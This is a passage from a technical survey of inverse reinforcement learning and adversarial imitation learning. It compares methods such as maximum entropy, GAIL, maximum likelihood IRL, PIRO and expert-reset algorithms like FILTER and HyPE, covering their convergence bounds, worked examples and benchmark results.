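| Maximum entropy | 87.69 | 20.73% | 88.28 (0.63) | 88.16 (0.67) |
| Maximum margin | 88.11 | 23.44% | 88.45 (0.78) | 87.91 (0.87) |
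| Policy matching | 88.58 | 26.46% | 88.26 (1.07) | 88.46 (0.64) |

Policy matching's lead over maximum entropy falls from 0.89 F1 points on the single test section, where their error reductions were 26.46% and 20.73%, to 0.30 points under cross-validation, where it is not statistically significant. Maximum entropy, maximum margin and policy matching all still did significantly better than the perceptron and MWAL under cross-validation. The effect of penalizing large weights also shows the risk of relying on one test section. The penalty raised MWAL's score on section 23 from 86.54 to 87.02, but under cross-validation it eliminated MWAL's entire advantage over the baseline.

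More data helped the leading methods most. With one section of training data, the methods reduced error on the test section by at most 5.6%. With twenty sections and no penalty, policy matching reduced it by 22.9%. The perceptron and MWAL fitted the training sentences best when there were few of them, but did worse than the leading three methods on new sentences.

The step size mattered much more for some methods than for others. Maximum entropy scored between 87.20 and 87.27 with constant steps and with steps proportional to $1/k$ or $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of the pass. Maximum margin scored 88.03 with constant steps but only 86.30 with $1/k$, a kind of schedule that in theory converges to the minimum. The theorem didn't apply to these runs because they had $\lambda = 0$, and steps that shrink that fast may not get far in 100 passes.

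### The missing guarantees

The projection version did worse than the baseline at every training-set size, scoring 76.81 with all twenty sections. The paper's introduction describes it as essentially indistinguishable from the perceptron and MWAL, but the perceptron scored 86.69 in the same test. Neu and Szepesvári wanted a parser that always gives the same tree for the same sentence, so they left out the final mixing step and used the single best set of weights. The 2004 theorem doesn't cover a single policy, so the poor result doesn't contradict it.

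They also dropped the mix from MWAL, and they replaced the step size for which Syed and Schapire proved their bound because it had done badly in preliminary runs. The guarantee would have been weak even with that step size, since with 3,392 features and 100 rounds, Syed and Schapire's analysis allows an average regret of almost half the full range of the scores. The maximum entropy method lost its exact matching guarantee too, because its gradient used only the 50 most probable trees for each sentence.

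Restoring the mix might not have helped much. A parser that attaches "at first sight" wrongly in one sentence and makes the opposite mistake in another can match the linguists' average rule counts exactly. It would get both trees wrong but still earn the same total reward as the linguists under any rule scores, which is all the 2004 guarantee covers. F1 measures agreement with the linguists' trees, so it suits policy matching and maximum margin planning better than methods designed to match value.

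The task also has deterministic transitions and an exact planner, so the experiment can't show how the algorithms handle the common difficulties of random transitions and a forward step that only approximates the best policy.

### The same contest on road networks

Route choice also has deterministic transitions but no single correct answer, because drivers choose different routes between the same two places. Ziebart and colleagues used over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The most likely route under the maximum entropy model covered at least 90% of the driver's route on 52.98% of 7,403 test trips. The figure was 46.56% for maximum margin planning and 50.37% for a model that, like policy matching, assigns probabilities to actions one junction at a time.

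That last model has a flaw called *label bias*. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the same place, and two of them share their first turn. Choosing junction by junction gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, while the maximum entropy model gives each route a third. Parsing avoids this problem because Neu and Szepesvári fixed the order of expansion, so only one sequence of expansions leads to each tree.

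*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) repeated the comparison on a far larger scale. Its road network had 200 million states, but it compared the algorithms on a smaller set of cities. With a linear reward, maximum margin planning predicted 42.4% of driving routes exactly, no better than hand-set penalties (42.7%), while maximum entropy reached 45.2%. A sparse linear reward raised maximum margin planning to 48.5% and maximum entropy to 49.2%, so changing the reward model improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm.

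## Updating the policy a little at a time, or only once

Most of the loops described so far solve a whole planning problem in every round. Value iteration multiplies its error by $\gamma$ in each sweep over the states, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ it needs about 690 sweeps to make the error a thousand times smaller. A thousand rounds would take about 690,000 sweeps. For a robot with too many states to list, each round requires a complete run of reinforcement learning, which can take hours.

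In 2007, Neu and Szepesvári suggested avoiding this computation by running both steps at once in small increments. The policy improves a little, the reward changes by even less, and neither update has to finish before the other begins.

### Why the policy can keep up

Suppose a reward step changes no single reward by more than $\eta$. As in the analysis of policy matching, the optimal values then move by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, and so do the values of any fixed policy. Let $e_k$ be the largest gap in round $k$ between the values of the learner's policy and the optimal values. A policy update multiplies the gap by at most $\gamma$. The reward step then moves both the policy's values and the optimal ones, so

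$$e_k \;\le\; \gamma\, e_{k-1} + \frac{2\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

However large the initial gap, it shrinks towards $2\eta/(1-\gamma)^2$ or less. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.0001$, that is 0.02. The policy stays close to optimal for a slowly changing reward, even though the learner never fully solves a planning problem. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) use this recursion to prove convergence in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*.

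Close values don't guarantee similar actions, because an exactly optimal policy can change abruptly when the values change slightly. Policy matching also had to avoid this problem. Zeng and colleagues add a bonus for randomness to the reward, as the maximum entropy method does. The best policy for this combined reward, called *soft-optimal*, is a Boltzmann policy, which changes smoothly with the values. In the example, every action probability ends up within about 4% of its soft-optimal value.

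### Policy gradients and adversarial imitation

Researchers were taking small policy steps years before they could prove rates for them. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, start from Abbeel and Ng's worst case but optimise the parameters $\theta$ of a single policy, such as the weights of a neural network:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|w\|_2 \le 1} \; w \cdot \big(\mu_E - \mu(\pi_\theta)\big).$$

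Each round goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and estimate its feature expectations $\mu$.
2. Inverse step: set $w = (\mu_E - \mu)/\|\mu_E - \mu\|_2$, the reward that puts the expert furthest ahead.
3. Forward step: change $\theta$ by one gradient step that raises the policy's value under $w \cdot \phi$.

The gradient estimates are very noisy, and a large step in a wrong direction can ruin the policy. A second version therefore uses a trust region, which limits how far the action probabilities can move in one step. In one test, each iteration took 8 to 9 seconds, the same as ordinary reinforcement learning with a known reward, so the inverse step added almost no time.

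The guarantee is weaker than Abbeel and Ng's. The distance to $\mu_E$ is convex in the feature expectations but not in $\theta$, so the method may stop at a local minimum, and there is no bound on how far that minimum is from the expert. In Ho and colleagues' experiments on 64-by-64 grids, though, the learned policies reached at least 98% of the performance of Syed and colleagues' linear program, which finds the global optimum. On a grid with 65,536 states, the method took about 4 minutes and the linear program 10, but the method computed exact gradients with value iteration, so these times don't apply to learning from simulated runs. In a highway simulator with 610 sensor inputs, the trust-region version imitated three human driving styles with mixed success. For example, the evasive driver averaged 149.5 km/h, while the learner averaged 110.4.

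This method still depends on hand-picked features. Ho and Ermon (2016) point out in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that if no reward built from these features explains the expert, a learner can match every feature and still behave differently. They prove that inverse reinforcement learning with a penalty on the reward, followed by reinforcement learning, amounts to bringing the learner's occupancy measure close to the expert's, while also giving the learner a bonus for randomness. The penalty determines how the method measures closeness. With no penalty and no limit on the reward, the match is exact, which is useless in a large environment because a finite set of demonstrations contains very few of the possible state-action pairs, and an exact match would prevent the learner from ever visiting the others.

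Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) measures closeness with a classifier, the *discriminator*. Its output $D(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the learner and not the expert. Leaving out the bonus for randomness, a survey of *imitation learning* gives the objective as

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; E_{\pi}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + E_{\pi_E}\big[\log(1 - D(s,a))\big].$$

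In each round, the program simulates the learner, updates the classifier $D$ with one gradient step, and updates the policy with one trust-region step, using $-\log D$ as the reward. The reward is therefore highest where the classifier labels the learner's behavior as the expert's.

Suppose the learner takes the three endless loops A, B and C in 30%, 30% and 40% of runs, while the expert takes them in 60%, 30% and 10%. The best classifier gives $D = 1/3$, $1/2$ and $4/5$, so the rewards are 1.10, 0.69 and 0.22, and the learner shifts towards A. Once the shares match, $D = 1/2$ for every loop and all three earn the same reward, which by then contains no information about what the expert wanted. Zeng and colleagues add that such rewards usually can't teach a new task, and that adversarial training can be unstable. Ho and Ermon's theorem describes the solution of the matching problem but doesn't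 show that alternating small steps will reach it.

### One policy step and one reward step per round

Zeng and colleagues proved a rate for a method of this kind. They fit the reward by maximum likelihood, and the reward $r_w(s,a)$ can be a neural network with parameters $w$. One round has four steps:

1. Compute the values $Q(s,a)$ of the current policy under $r_w$ plus the bonus for randomness.
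2. Forward step: set the new policy to $\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(Q(s,a)\big)$.
3. Draw one expert demonstration and simulate one run of the new policy.
4. Inverse step: add to $w$ the step size $\alpha$ times

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla r_w(s^E_t, a^E_t) \;-\; \sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla r_w(s_t, a_t).$$

With a linear reward, $\nabla r_w$ is $\phi$, so the inverse step is the maximum entropy update computed from a single pair of runs.

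The proof assumes that step 1 is exact, that the influence of the starting state decays geometrically under every policy, and that the gradient of $r_w$ is bounded and varies smoothly with $w$. The user fixes the number of rounds $K$ and sets the reward step size $\alpha$ proportional to $1/\sqrt K$. With this choice, the error in the policy's log-probabilities and the squared gradient of the likelihood, each averaged over the rounds, are both $O(1/\sqrt K)$. The step size balances two effects, since larger steps would leave the policy further behind the reward and smaller ones would slow the reward's progress.

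Zeng and colleagues describe the rate as $O(\varepsilon^{-2})$ rounds for an error of $\varepsilon$, where the error is the *squared* gradient. Halving the bound on the gradient itself takes 16 times as many rounds. (Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also state $O(\varepsilon^{-2})$, for an alternating method that learns a whole probability distribution of rewards for each state and action.)

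The theorem guarantees convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. If the reward is a neural network, this may be a poor local optimum. If the reward is linear, the likelihood is concave, so a stationary point is a global maximum. (With random transitions and a fixed set of demonstrations, step 4 really follows the min-max objective that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour studied, which stays convex.)

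With linear rewards, the theorem also bounds the learner's shortfall. The gradient is $\mu_E - \mu(\pi_w)$, where $\pi_w$ is the soft-optimal policy for $w$. A small gradient therefore means that the feature expectations nearly match, and the matching argument limits the shortfall under every linear reward with $\|w\|_2 \le 1$. The distance between the feature expectations falls at least as fast as $K^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for $n$ rounds of the projection version, but each round takes far less computation than a projection round. With a neural network reward, a zero gradient means only that learner and expert accumulate equal totals of the partial derivatives of $r_w$. The true reward may not be a combination of those derivatives, so the theorem doesn't bound the shortfall.

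The team tested the method on five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with one demonstration each. They replaced steps 1 and 2 with a few updates of soft actor-critic, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. On the four-legged Ant, the expert scored 5,926, maximum likelihood 4,984, GAIL 1,154 and behavioural cloning 760. The closest competitor was f-IRL, which matches how often the learner and the expert visit each state. It also alternates small steps but has no convergence proof. The better of two versions of maximum likelihood beat f-IRL by 1 to 9% on each robot.

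Zeng and colleagues also trained a disabled version of Ant with the reward they had learned from the ordinary one. It scored 188, compared with 156 for f-IRL's reward and 320 for the true reward.

### No-regret updates for both players

*Online Apprenticeship Learning* (Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) bounds the learner's shortfall directly, including the shortfall during training. It returns to the game in which the learner chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the reward. In Syed and Schapire's algorithm, the learner responds to each reward with an optimal policy, whereas here both players take small steps by mirror descent, a form of gradient descent that penalises moving far from the last choice.

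In their setting, an episode lasts $H$ steps, the transition probabilities are unknown, and the reward can be any function with values between 0 and 1. (They work with costs, which only reverses the signs.) After each episode the program makes two updates:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(\eta\, Q_k(s,a)\big),$$

$$r_{k+1}(s,a) = \text{clip}\Big[\, r_k(s,a) + \alpha\big(\hat d_E(s,a) - \hat d_k(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

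In the first update, $\eta$ is a step size and $Q_k$ includes a bonus that makes the learner explore actions it has rarely tried. The second update raises the reward wherever the expert goes more often than the learner, then clips it to between 0 and 1. Strictly, each time step within the episode has its own policy and reward.

The proof relaxes the one for MWAL. An optimal policy does at least as well as the expert in every round, whereas a no-regret learner does so only on average, up to its regret $\text{Reg}_\pi$. Adding the reward player's regret $\text{Reg}_r$ and the error in the demonstrations gives

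$$\max_r \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[V_r(\pi_E) - V_r(\pi_k)\big] \;\le\; \text{Reg}_\pi + \text{Reg}_r + 2K \max_r \big|r \cdot (d_E - \hat d_E)\big|.$$

Bounding each term and dividing by $K$ shows that, with high probability, the average shortfall after $K$ episodes and $m$ demonstrations is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{H^4 |S|^2 |A|}{K}} + \sqrt{\frac{H^3 |S||A|}{m}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. More practice shrinks the first term, and only more demonstrations shrink the second. The bound holds for the true reward, whatever it is, and applies to an equal mix of the $K$ policies. It doesn't require the environment to forget its starting state.

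With 10 steps, 100 states, 4 actions and a maximum total reward of 10, reducing each term to 1 takes 400 million episodes and 400,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants and logarithms. If every reward is allowed, the learner must match the expert's visits to every state and action. In a branching environment, the number of states can grow exponentially with $H$, so small policy steps don't remove the difficulty of exploration.

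In a small environment, averaged over 400 runs, the exploration bonus lowered the total shortfall for every number of demonstrations that Shani and colleagues tried. They also built a neural-network version, which the theorem doesn't cover, and gave it 10 demonstrations for each MuJoCo task. It outperformed GAIL overall, even when its reward was linear in the state features. Ho and Ermon had seen linear rewards as a serious limitation, but this result suggests that a linear reward can lead to a good policy even when it is wrong in detail.

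### A trust region for the reward

In both of these methods, a single round can make the fit to the expert worse. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the likelihood of the demonstrations from falling between rounds. Their theory assumes exact policy optimisation, so each round again requires solving the full planning problem.

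Let $J(\pi, r)$ be a policy's value including the bonus for randomness. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood is the expert's value minus the best achievable one:

$$\ell(w) = J(\pi_E, r_w) - \max_\pi J(\pi, r_w).$$

This is awkward to optimise because the best policy changes with $w$. Chen and colleagues therefore freeze the policy at the optimum $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the old reward $r_{\text{old}}$, and define $\ell_{\text{old}}(w) = J(\pi_E, r_w) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}, r_w)$. The two functions agree in value and slope at the old reward. Elsewhere the frozen one is too optimistic, since it ignores how the learner will adapt. Their main theorem limits the optimism:

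$$\ell(w) \;\ge\; \ell_{\text{old}}(w) - C \max_{s,a} \big|r_w(s,a) - r_{\text{old}}(s,a)\big|, \qquad C \ge \frac{2|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the likelihood, and the two are equal at the old reward. If the inverse step maximises this bound, the likelihood can't fall. This technique is called minorise-maximise.

$C$ is so large that the reward can't move at all. The discounted visits of expert and learner each add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so if the largest change to any reward is $\epsilon$, $\ell_{\text{old}}$ rises by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The penalty is $C\epsilon$, which is always larger. With two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards of at most 1, the gain is at most $20\epsilon$, while the full formula for $C$ makes the penalty about $111{,}000\epsilon$. The old reward is therefore always the best choice, and the likelihood never falls, but only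 because the reward never changes. Chen and colleagues do say that $C$ is often too large, and in a footnote they set aside the case in which the old reward is already a local maximum of the bound, but by this calculation that case always occurs.

Trust-region methods for policies avoid the problem because, for small steps, the penalty grows with the square of the step while the gain grows in proportion to it. The same argument applies to reward updates. Zeng and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the gradient of the likelihood changes by at most $L$ per unit change in $w$. With exact planning and exact gradients, an ordinary gradient step of size $\alpha \le 1/L$ then raises the log-likelihood by at least $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|\nabla \ell\|_2^2$. But this improvement doesn't bound the learner's shortfall, because the likelihood can level off at a poor local optimum.

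The practical algorithm, PIRO, drops the theory's constant and adjusts the penalty to keep each reward change near a target size. It also replaces exact planning with several rounds of soft actor-critic. Chen and colleagues tested it with one demonstration per MuJoCo task and averaged the results over five runs. The table lists Zeng and colleagues' 2022 scores first, then Chen and colleagues' 2025 scores.

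| Task | Expert | GAIL | f-IRL | Maximum likelihood | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 / 5,926 | 1,154 / 997 | 4,572 / 980 | 4,984 / 5,383 | – / 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,351 / 5,501 | 3,016 / 508 | 5,244 / 470 | 5,241 / 5,573 | – / 5,955 |
| Walker | 5,344 / 5,525 | 1,113 / 4,158 | 4,464 / 244 | 4,505 / 4,795 | – / 5,644 |
| Hopper | 3,593 / 3,633 | 2,816 / 3,536 | 3,075 / 362 | 3,122 / 3,316 | – / 3,362 |
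| Half-Cheetah | 5,098 / 12,266 | 3,302 / 1,299 | 4,376 / −1 | 4,087 / 11,873 | – / 12,587 |

PIRO scored higher than the expert on every task except Hopper, where GAIL did better. PIRO beat maximum likelihood by 1 to 18%. The comparison with f-IRL is hard to trust, because f-IRL scored close to maximum likelihood in the 2022 experiments but failed on every task in the 2025 ones. Chen and colleagues changed only the batch size and training length from each method's original settings, which may have hurt some methods much more than others.

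PIRO's advantage was clearer on harder tasks. In three mazes it scored 25.7, 9.4 and 8.8. The expert scored 35.6, 26.9 and 11.5, and the best scores by any other method were 11.9, 3.4 and 3.4. An iteration of PIRO took 96 to 178 seconds, about the same as maximum likelihood but far longer than GAIL's 3 to 14 seconds.

### Fitting the policy and the reward once each

Some recent methods have no loop between reward and policy. They assume that the expert is soft-optimal, in which case the expert's action probabilities already reveal a good deal about the values:

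$$\log \pi_E(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from the fact that $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$ is a reward that explains the expert. A classifier can estimate it from the demonstrations. The soft-optimal policy for this estimated reward is the cloned policy, so optimising a policy for it gains nothing over behavioural cloning.

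To select a more meaningful reward, the designer has to fix part of it in advance by choosing reference action probabilities $q(a \mid s)$ and stating their average reward $g(s)$ in every state. For instance, the designer might declare that doing nothing always earns zero. The method then solves

$$Q(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s) - g(s) + \gamma\, E_{s'}\Big[\sum_{a'} q(a' \mid s')\, Q(s', a')\Big]$$

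by repeated regression and returns $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_b q(b \mid s)\, Q(s,b) + g(s)$. The equation evaluates a fixed policy, so it involves no search for a better one.

The reward the method returns depends on what the designer declares. Suppose the true reward on the two-lane road is 1 for each step in the right lane. A soft-optimal expert then picks the right lane with probability 0.711 from either lane. If the designer declares that picking the left lane has reward 0, the method returns a reward of 0.9 for picking the right lane. That reward ranks all policies on this road correctly. But if roadworks divert every car that picks the right lane onto the shoulder, the recovered reward for picking it is still 0.9, while the true reward is 0.

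The paper bounds the error in the recovered reward but not the shortfall of a policy trained on it. The bound requires the demonstrations to cover the reference actions. It becomes very weak when the expert almost never takes some actions, because the logarithm of a tiny probability is hard to estimate.

In a synthetic test over 100 runs, with 200 demonstrations and a rare reference action, the mean squared error was 0.91, compared with 2.60 for DeepPQR, an earlier method that needs a single reference action. With 2,500 demonstrations and a more common reference action, the error was 0.60, compared with 0.70 for DeepPQR. Both methods started from a policy estimated with alternating updates by AIRL, an adversarial relative of GAIL, so this comparison didn't avoid the alternating loop. Another test in the paper used plain behavioural cloning to estimate the starting policy.

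For continuous actions, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, use a diffusion policy, a model that learns to turn random noise into expert-like actions. Training it also yields an estimate of the *score* $\nabla_a \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$, the direction in which a small change makes an action more typical of the expert. Since $V(s)$ doesn't depend on the action, the score gives the slope of $Q$ with respect to the action, up to a known scale. The algorithm runs each stage once:

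1. Train the diffusion policy, fit a $Q$ whose slope matches the score, and compute $V$ from $Q$.
2. Fit an offset $b(s)$ to correct $Q$ and $V$ in each state.
3. Train a reward network to predict $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$.

Chen and colleagues prove that stage 1 recovers the expert's $Q$ up to an offset in each state if the expert is exactly soft-optimal and the score is exact. The expert's choices alone don't determine this offset. Stage 2 picks one by favouring small rewards and setting the value to zero in states where the task has ended, but it isn't guaranteed to pick the true one. Chen and colleagues give no bound on the error in the reward or on the shortfall of a policy trained with it.

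The method took 0.43 hours on the smallest maze, compared with 1.38 for AIRL and 9.76 for Zeng and colleagues' maximum likelihood method. Across six tasks, its total time, including training the diffusion policy, was 41 to 69% less than the fastest competitor's. But the algorithm stops once it has a reward, so a user who wants a policy has to run reinforcement learning afterwards.

The recovered rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones. Maximum likelihood came second with 0.69. The results got worse when Chen and colleagues used only half or a quarter of the demonstrations, because stage 1 learns the values only near actions the expert took.

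## Starting practice from the expert's states

Abbeel and Ng's bound counts calls to a planner, however long each call takes. When the transition probabilities are unknown, the learner can't plan and has to practise, so the relevant measure is the number of steps it takes in the environment. A single round of forward reinforcement learning can take too many steps to be practical. Swamy and colleagues find it odd to solve a fairly easy problem, copying an expert, by repeatedly solving a much harder one, so they use the demonstrations to make the practice easier.

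### A tree with one rewarding leaf

Suppose an episode lasts $T$ steps and the learner walks down a tree with $|A|$ branches at every node. The tree has $|A|^T$ leaves, and the expert always reaches the leftmost one. Each allowed reward is 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else. Only the reward that is 1 at the expert's leaf gives the expert a higher return than a learner who ends up elsewhere, so the inverse step picks that reward.

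The forward step then has to find the leaf. The learner knows the reward but not the transitions, so it can't tell which sequence of actions leads there. Every other leaf earns 0, so the learner also can't tell where a failed path went wrong. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm has to try one path after another, and with 4 actions and 20 steps there are about 1.1 trillion of them. Swamy and colleagues use this tree to prove that the loop can need on the order of $|A|^T$ interactions to reach half the best possible value. The bound holds whether the learner responds to the latest reward or to the average of all past rewards.

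This lower bound applies to loops that use the demonstrations only to choose the reward, and not in the forward step. Behavioural cloning solves the tree after one demonstration, by going left.

### Working backwards from the end

The remedy is to place the learner in a state that the expert visited and let it practise from there. Swamy and colleagues adapt policy search by dynamic programming, a 2003 method for known rewards. Their version, MMDP (moment matching by dynamic programming), learns a separate policy for each time step, starting with the last. For step $t$ it does the following:

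1. Reset the learner to a state that the expert visited at step $t$.
2. Take a random action, then follow the policies already learned for the later steps until the episode ends.
3. After many such runs, choose the policy $\pi_t$ that does best in a small game. The reward player looks for a reward under which the expert's action at step $t$ beats $\pi_t$'s action by as much as possible, with the learned policies taking over afterwards in both cases.

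The error $\varepsilon_t$ is the expert's remaining lead in this game, divided by $T$.

On the tree, the learner starts one step above the expert's leaf and needs $|A|$ trials to find the right branch. It then starts two steps above, with the last move already known, and again needs $|A|$ trials. With 4 actions and 20 steps, repeating this up to the root takes 80 trials instead of 1.1 trillion.

In general, if $\Pi$ is the set of policies and $\mathcal{F}$ the set of rewards, each step of MMDP needs at most

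$$O\!\left(\frac{T^3|A|^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{|\Pi||\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}\right)$$

interactions to bring $\varepsilon_t$ below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. One factor of $T$ is the length of a run. The other two come from the range of the total reward, but the proof overlooks that $\varepsilon_t$ is already divided by $T$, so $T$ would do in place of $T^3$.

NRMM (no-regret moment matching) learns a single policy for all steps, which is more practical when episodes are long. In each run, the learner starts from an expert state at a random time, takes one random action and then follows its current policy to the end. The inverse step picks the reward that best separates expert from learner, and a no-regret algorithm updates the policy using the runs from all rounds so far. The work per round has the same bound as for MMDP. The number of rounds needed depends on the problem,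 but for many no-regret algorithms the average error after $N$ rounds falls as $1/\sqrt N$ or faster.

### The price of resets

The performance gap between the expert and MMDP's policies is the sum, over the $T$ steps, of what the learner loses by replacing the expert's action with its own at that step. Each loss is at most $T\varepsilon_t$, so the total is at most $\bar\varepsilon T^2$, where $\bar\varepsilon$ is the average of the $\varepsilon_t$. NRMM has a bound of the same form.

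The shortfall can be this large. Suppose that at the first step one action is safe and the other sends the learner over a cliff, where it loses 1 at every remaining step. Suppose also that the policy for the first step picks the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon T$ and the later policies make no errors on the expert's states. The error averaged over the $T$ steps is then about $\varepsilon$, but the learner loses about $\varepsilon T^2$ on average. With $T = 100$ and an average error of 0.001, it falls in one episode out of ten and loses about 10 points per episode on average.

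If every practice run began at the true start, the measured error of the same policy would be $\varepsilon T$, and the bound would be linear in $T$. Resets spread practice over $T$ starting times, so a serious mistake at the true start adds only a little to the average error.

MMDP can do better than behavioural cloning, although cloning has a bound of the same quadratic form and needs no practice. Swamy and colleagues show this with a grid of three rows. At each step the learner can move up, move down or stay in its row. The expert stays in the middle row, and the goal is to keep out of the bottom one. Suppose the policy for the second step slips down with probability $\varepsilon T$, and all later policies go straight. Cloning copies the expert's first move and loses $\varepsilon T(T-1)$ on average. MMDP tries out first moves together with the faulty second-step policy, so it learns to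 move up first. A slip then only returns it to the middle row, and it loses nothing.

MMDP can depart from the expert here because the top row is as good as the middle one. If the allowed rewards included one for staying in the middle row, moving up would lose that reward, and the learner would have to weigh the loss against the risk of the slip.

### Mixing expert states with ordinary starts

FILTER (fast inverted loop training via expert resets) modifies NRMM by using an expert reset with probability $\alpha$ and an ordinary run otherwise. With $\alpha = 1$ it is NRMM, and with $\alpha = 0$ it is essentially the usual loop. Its shortfall is at most

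$$\min\big(\bar\varepsilon\,T^2,\; \bar\varepsilon_{\text{RL}}\,T\big),$$

where $\bar\varepsilon$ is the error from the expert's states and $\bar\varepsilon_{\text{RL}}$ the error from ordinary starts. Swamy and colleagues admit that they can't prove much more, because doing well on a mixture of starts doesn't readily imply a bound for either kind alone.

They tested FILTER on three walking robots in the PyBullet simulator (Walker, Hopper and Half-Cheetah) and on two large mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross. The learners had 25 demonstrations for the walking robots, which is enough for cloning to match the expert, so the team made the tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one, which never happened in the demonstrations. The baselines were cloning and an improved version of GAIL identical to FILTER with $\alpha = 0$. Over 10 runs per task, two versions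 of FILTER outperformed both baselines on four of the five tasks and found good policies with far fewer interactions than the improved GAIL. The paper shows these results only as curves. A half-and-half mix worked best for walking and $\alpha = 1$ worked best for the mazes, which fits the theory, since exploration is hardest in a maze.

FILTER updated the policy on every state visited after a reset, whereas the theory uses only the first, and this could weaken the guarantee by a factor of $T$. In the mazes, according to the paper's appendix, both FILTER and the improved GAIL also trained directly on the expert's recorded transitions, so resets can explain FILTER's lead over the improved GAIL there but not all of its performance.

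### Expert data without resets

A simulator can usually start from any of the expert's states, provided that the demonstrations record everything it needs, such as speeds as well as positions. A physical robot usually can't be started this way. For example, nobody can place a robot learning a backflip in mid-air, halfway through the turn (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024, *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

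Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a weaker requirement for the forward step that doesn't mention resets. If $r_i$ is the reward in round $i$ and $V_{r_i}$ the value under it, the policies only have to satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[V_{r_i}(\pi_E) - V_{r_i}(\pi_i)\big] \le \text{Reg}_\pi$$

for some $\text{Reg}_\pi$ that is small compared with $N$. As in Shani and colleagues' proof, the two players' regrets add up, so the average policy's shortfall is at most $(\text{Reg}_\pi + \text{Reg}_r)/N$. The difference is that the learner only has to keep up with the expert, not with the best policy. Suppose the current reward is 1 at the expert's leaf and 2 at some other leaf. Finding the best policy may take a search of the whole tree, but going left already meets the condition.

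Ren and colleagues give two algorithms, HyPE and HyPER. HyPE estimates action values from a mixture of the expert's transitions and the learner's own, so the learner sees good states without having to find them. After $M$ policy updates per round, its shortfall is of order $T^2/\sqrt M$ plus the reward player's average regret. This bound relies on strong assumptions about the environment and the value estimates. HyPER fits a model of the transitions to the same mixture and resets the learner to expert states inside the model, where resets are always possible. HyPER's bound includes a term $2T^2\sqrt{\bar\varepsilon_M}$, where $\bar\varepsilon_M$ is the model's error, so a poor model can lead to a large shortfall over long episodes.

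On four MuJoCo robots, with 64 demonstrations and random disturbances, HyPE and HyPER approached the expert's performance with fewer interactions than FILTER, cloning and three other baselines. HyPER needed 150,000 steps, while the model-free methods ran for a million. Ren and colleagues suspect that their methods beat FILTER because FILTER uses only the expert's states, while theirs also use the expert's actions. With 5 demonstrations, HyPE was still the fastest model-free method, but HyPER did badly, probably because it had too little data to learn an accurate model.

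In the large mazes, FILTER without the expert's transitions scored zero. HyPE scored above zero but below cloning, and it beat cloning only with resets added. HyPER beat cloning without resets in the real environment, and it caught up with cloning after about a tenth of the interactions that HyPE with resets needed. The mazes seem to require both expert data and some form of reset, real or simulated. (On three other simulated locomotion tasks, a 2025 method that learns a model of the environment outperformed HyPE, according to *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025).)

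Adding expert data to the learner's own is easy and often helps a lot. In *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, Wu and Choudhury (2024) also used the expert's next action to estimate the value of the next state, since the learner's action there may still be poor. Their method reached 70% of the expert's score 2.1 to 3.4 times faster on three MuJoCo robots and 18 times faster on Hopper.

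In the worst case, though, expert data alone doesn't remove the need to explore. Wu, Swamy and colleagues point out that, on the tree, an ordinary algorithm may still try every other path before it learns that they are worthless. They propose *pessimistic* value estimates, which treat any action missing from the data as bad. If rewards are at least −1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, such an estimate can give the unseen branches a value of −10, and the learner goes left without trying them.

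Another shortcut is to clone the expert first and then run the loop from the cloned policy. In practice this helps little, because the policy gets worse again in the first rounds. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trace the problem to the initial reward, which is random and pulls the good policy away from the expert. They start the reward at $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, where $\pi$ is the cloned policy. If the expert is soft-optimal and the cloning exact, this reward gives the same difference in value between any two policies as the true reward does. It also makes exploration easier because, on the tree, it penalises a wrong turn immediately, whereas the original reward is zero until the last step. In their bound, the error from a bad initial reward is divided by the number of rounds, so a good initial reward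 matters mainly early in training.

### Experts that the learner can't copy

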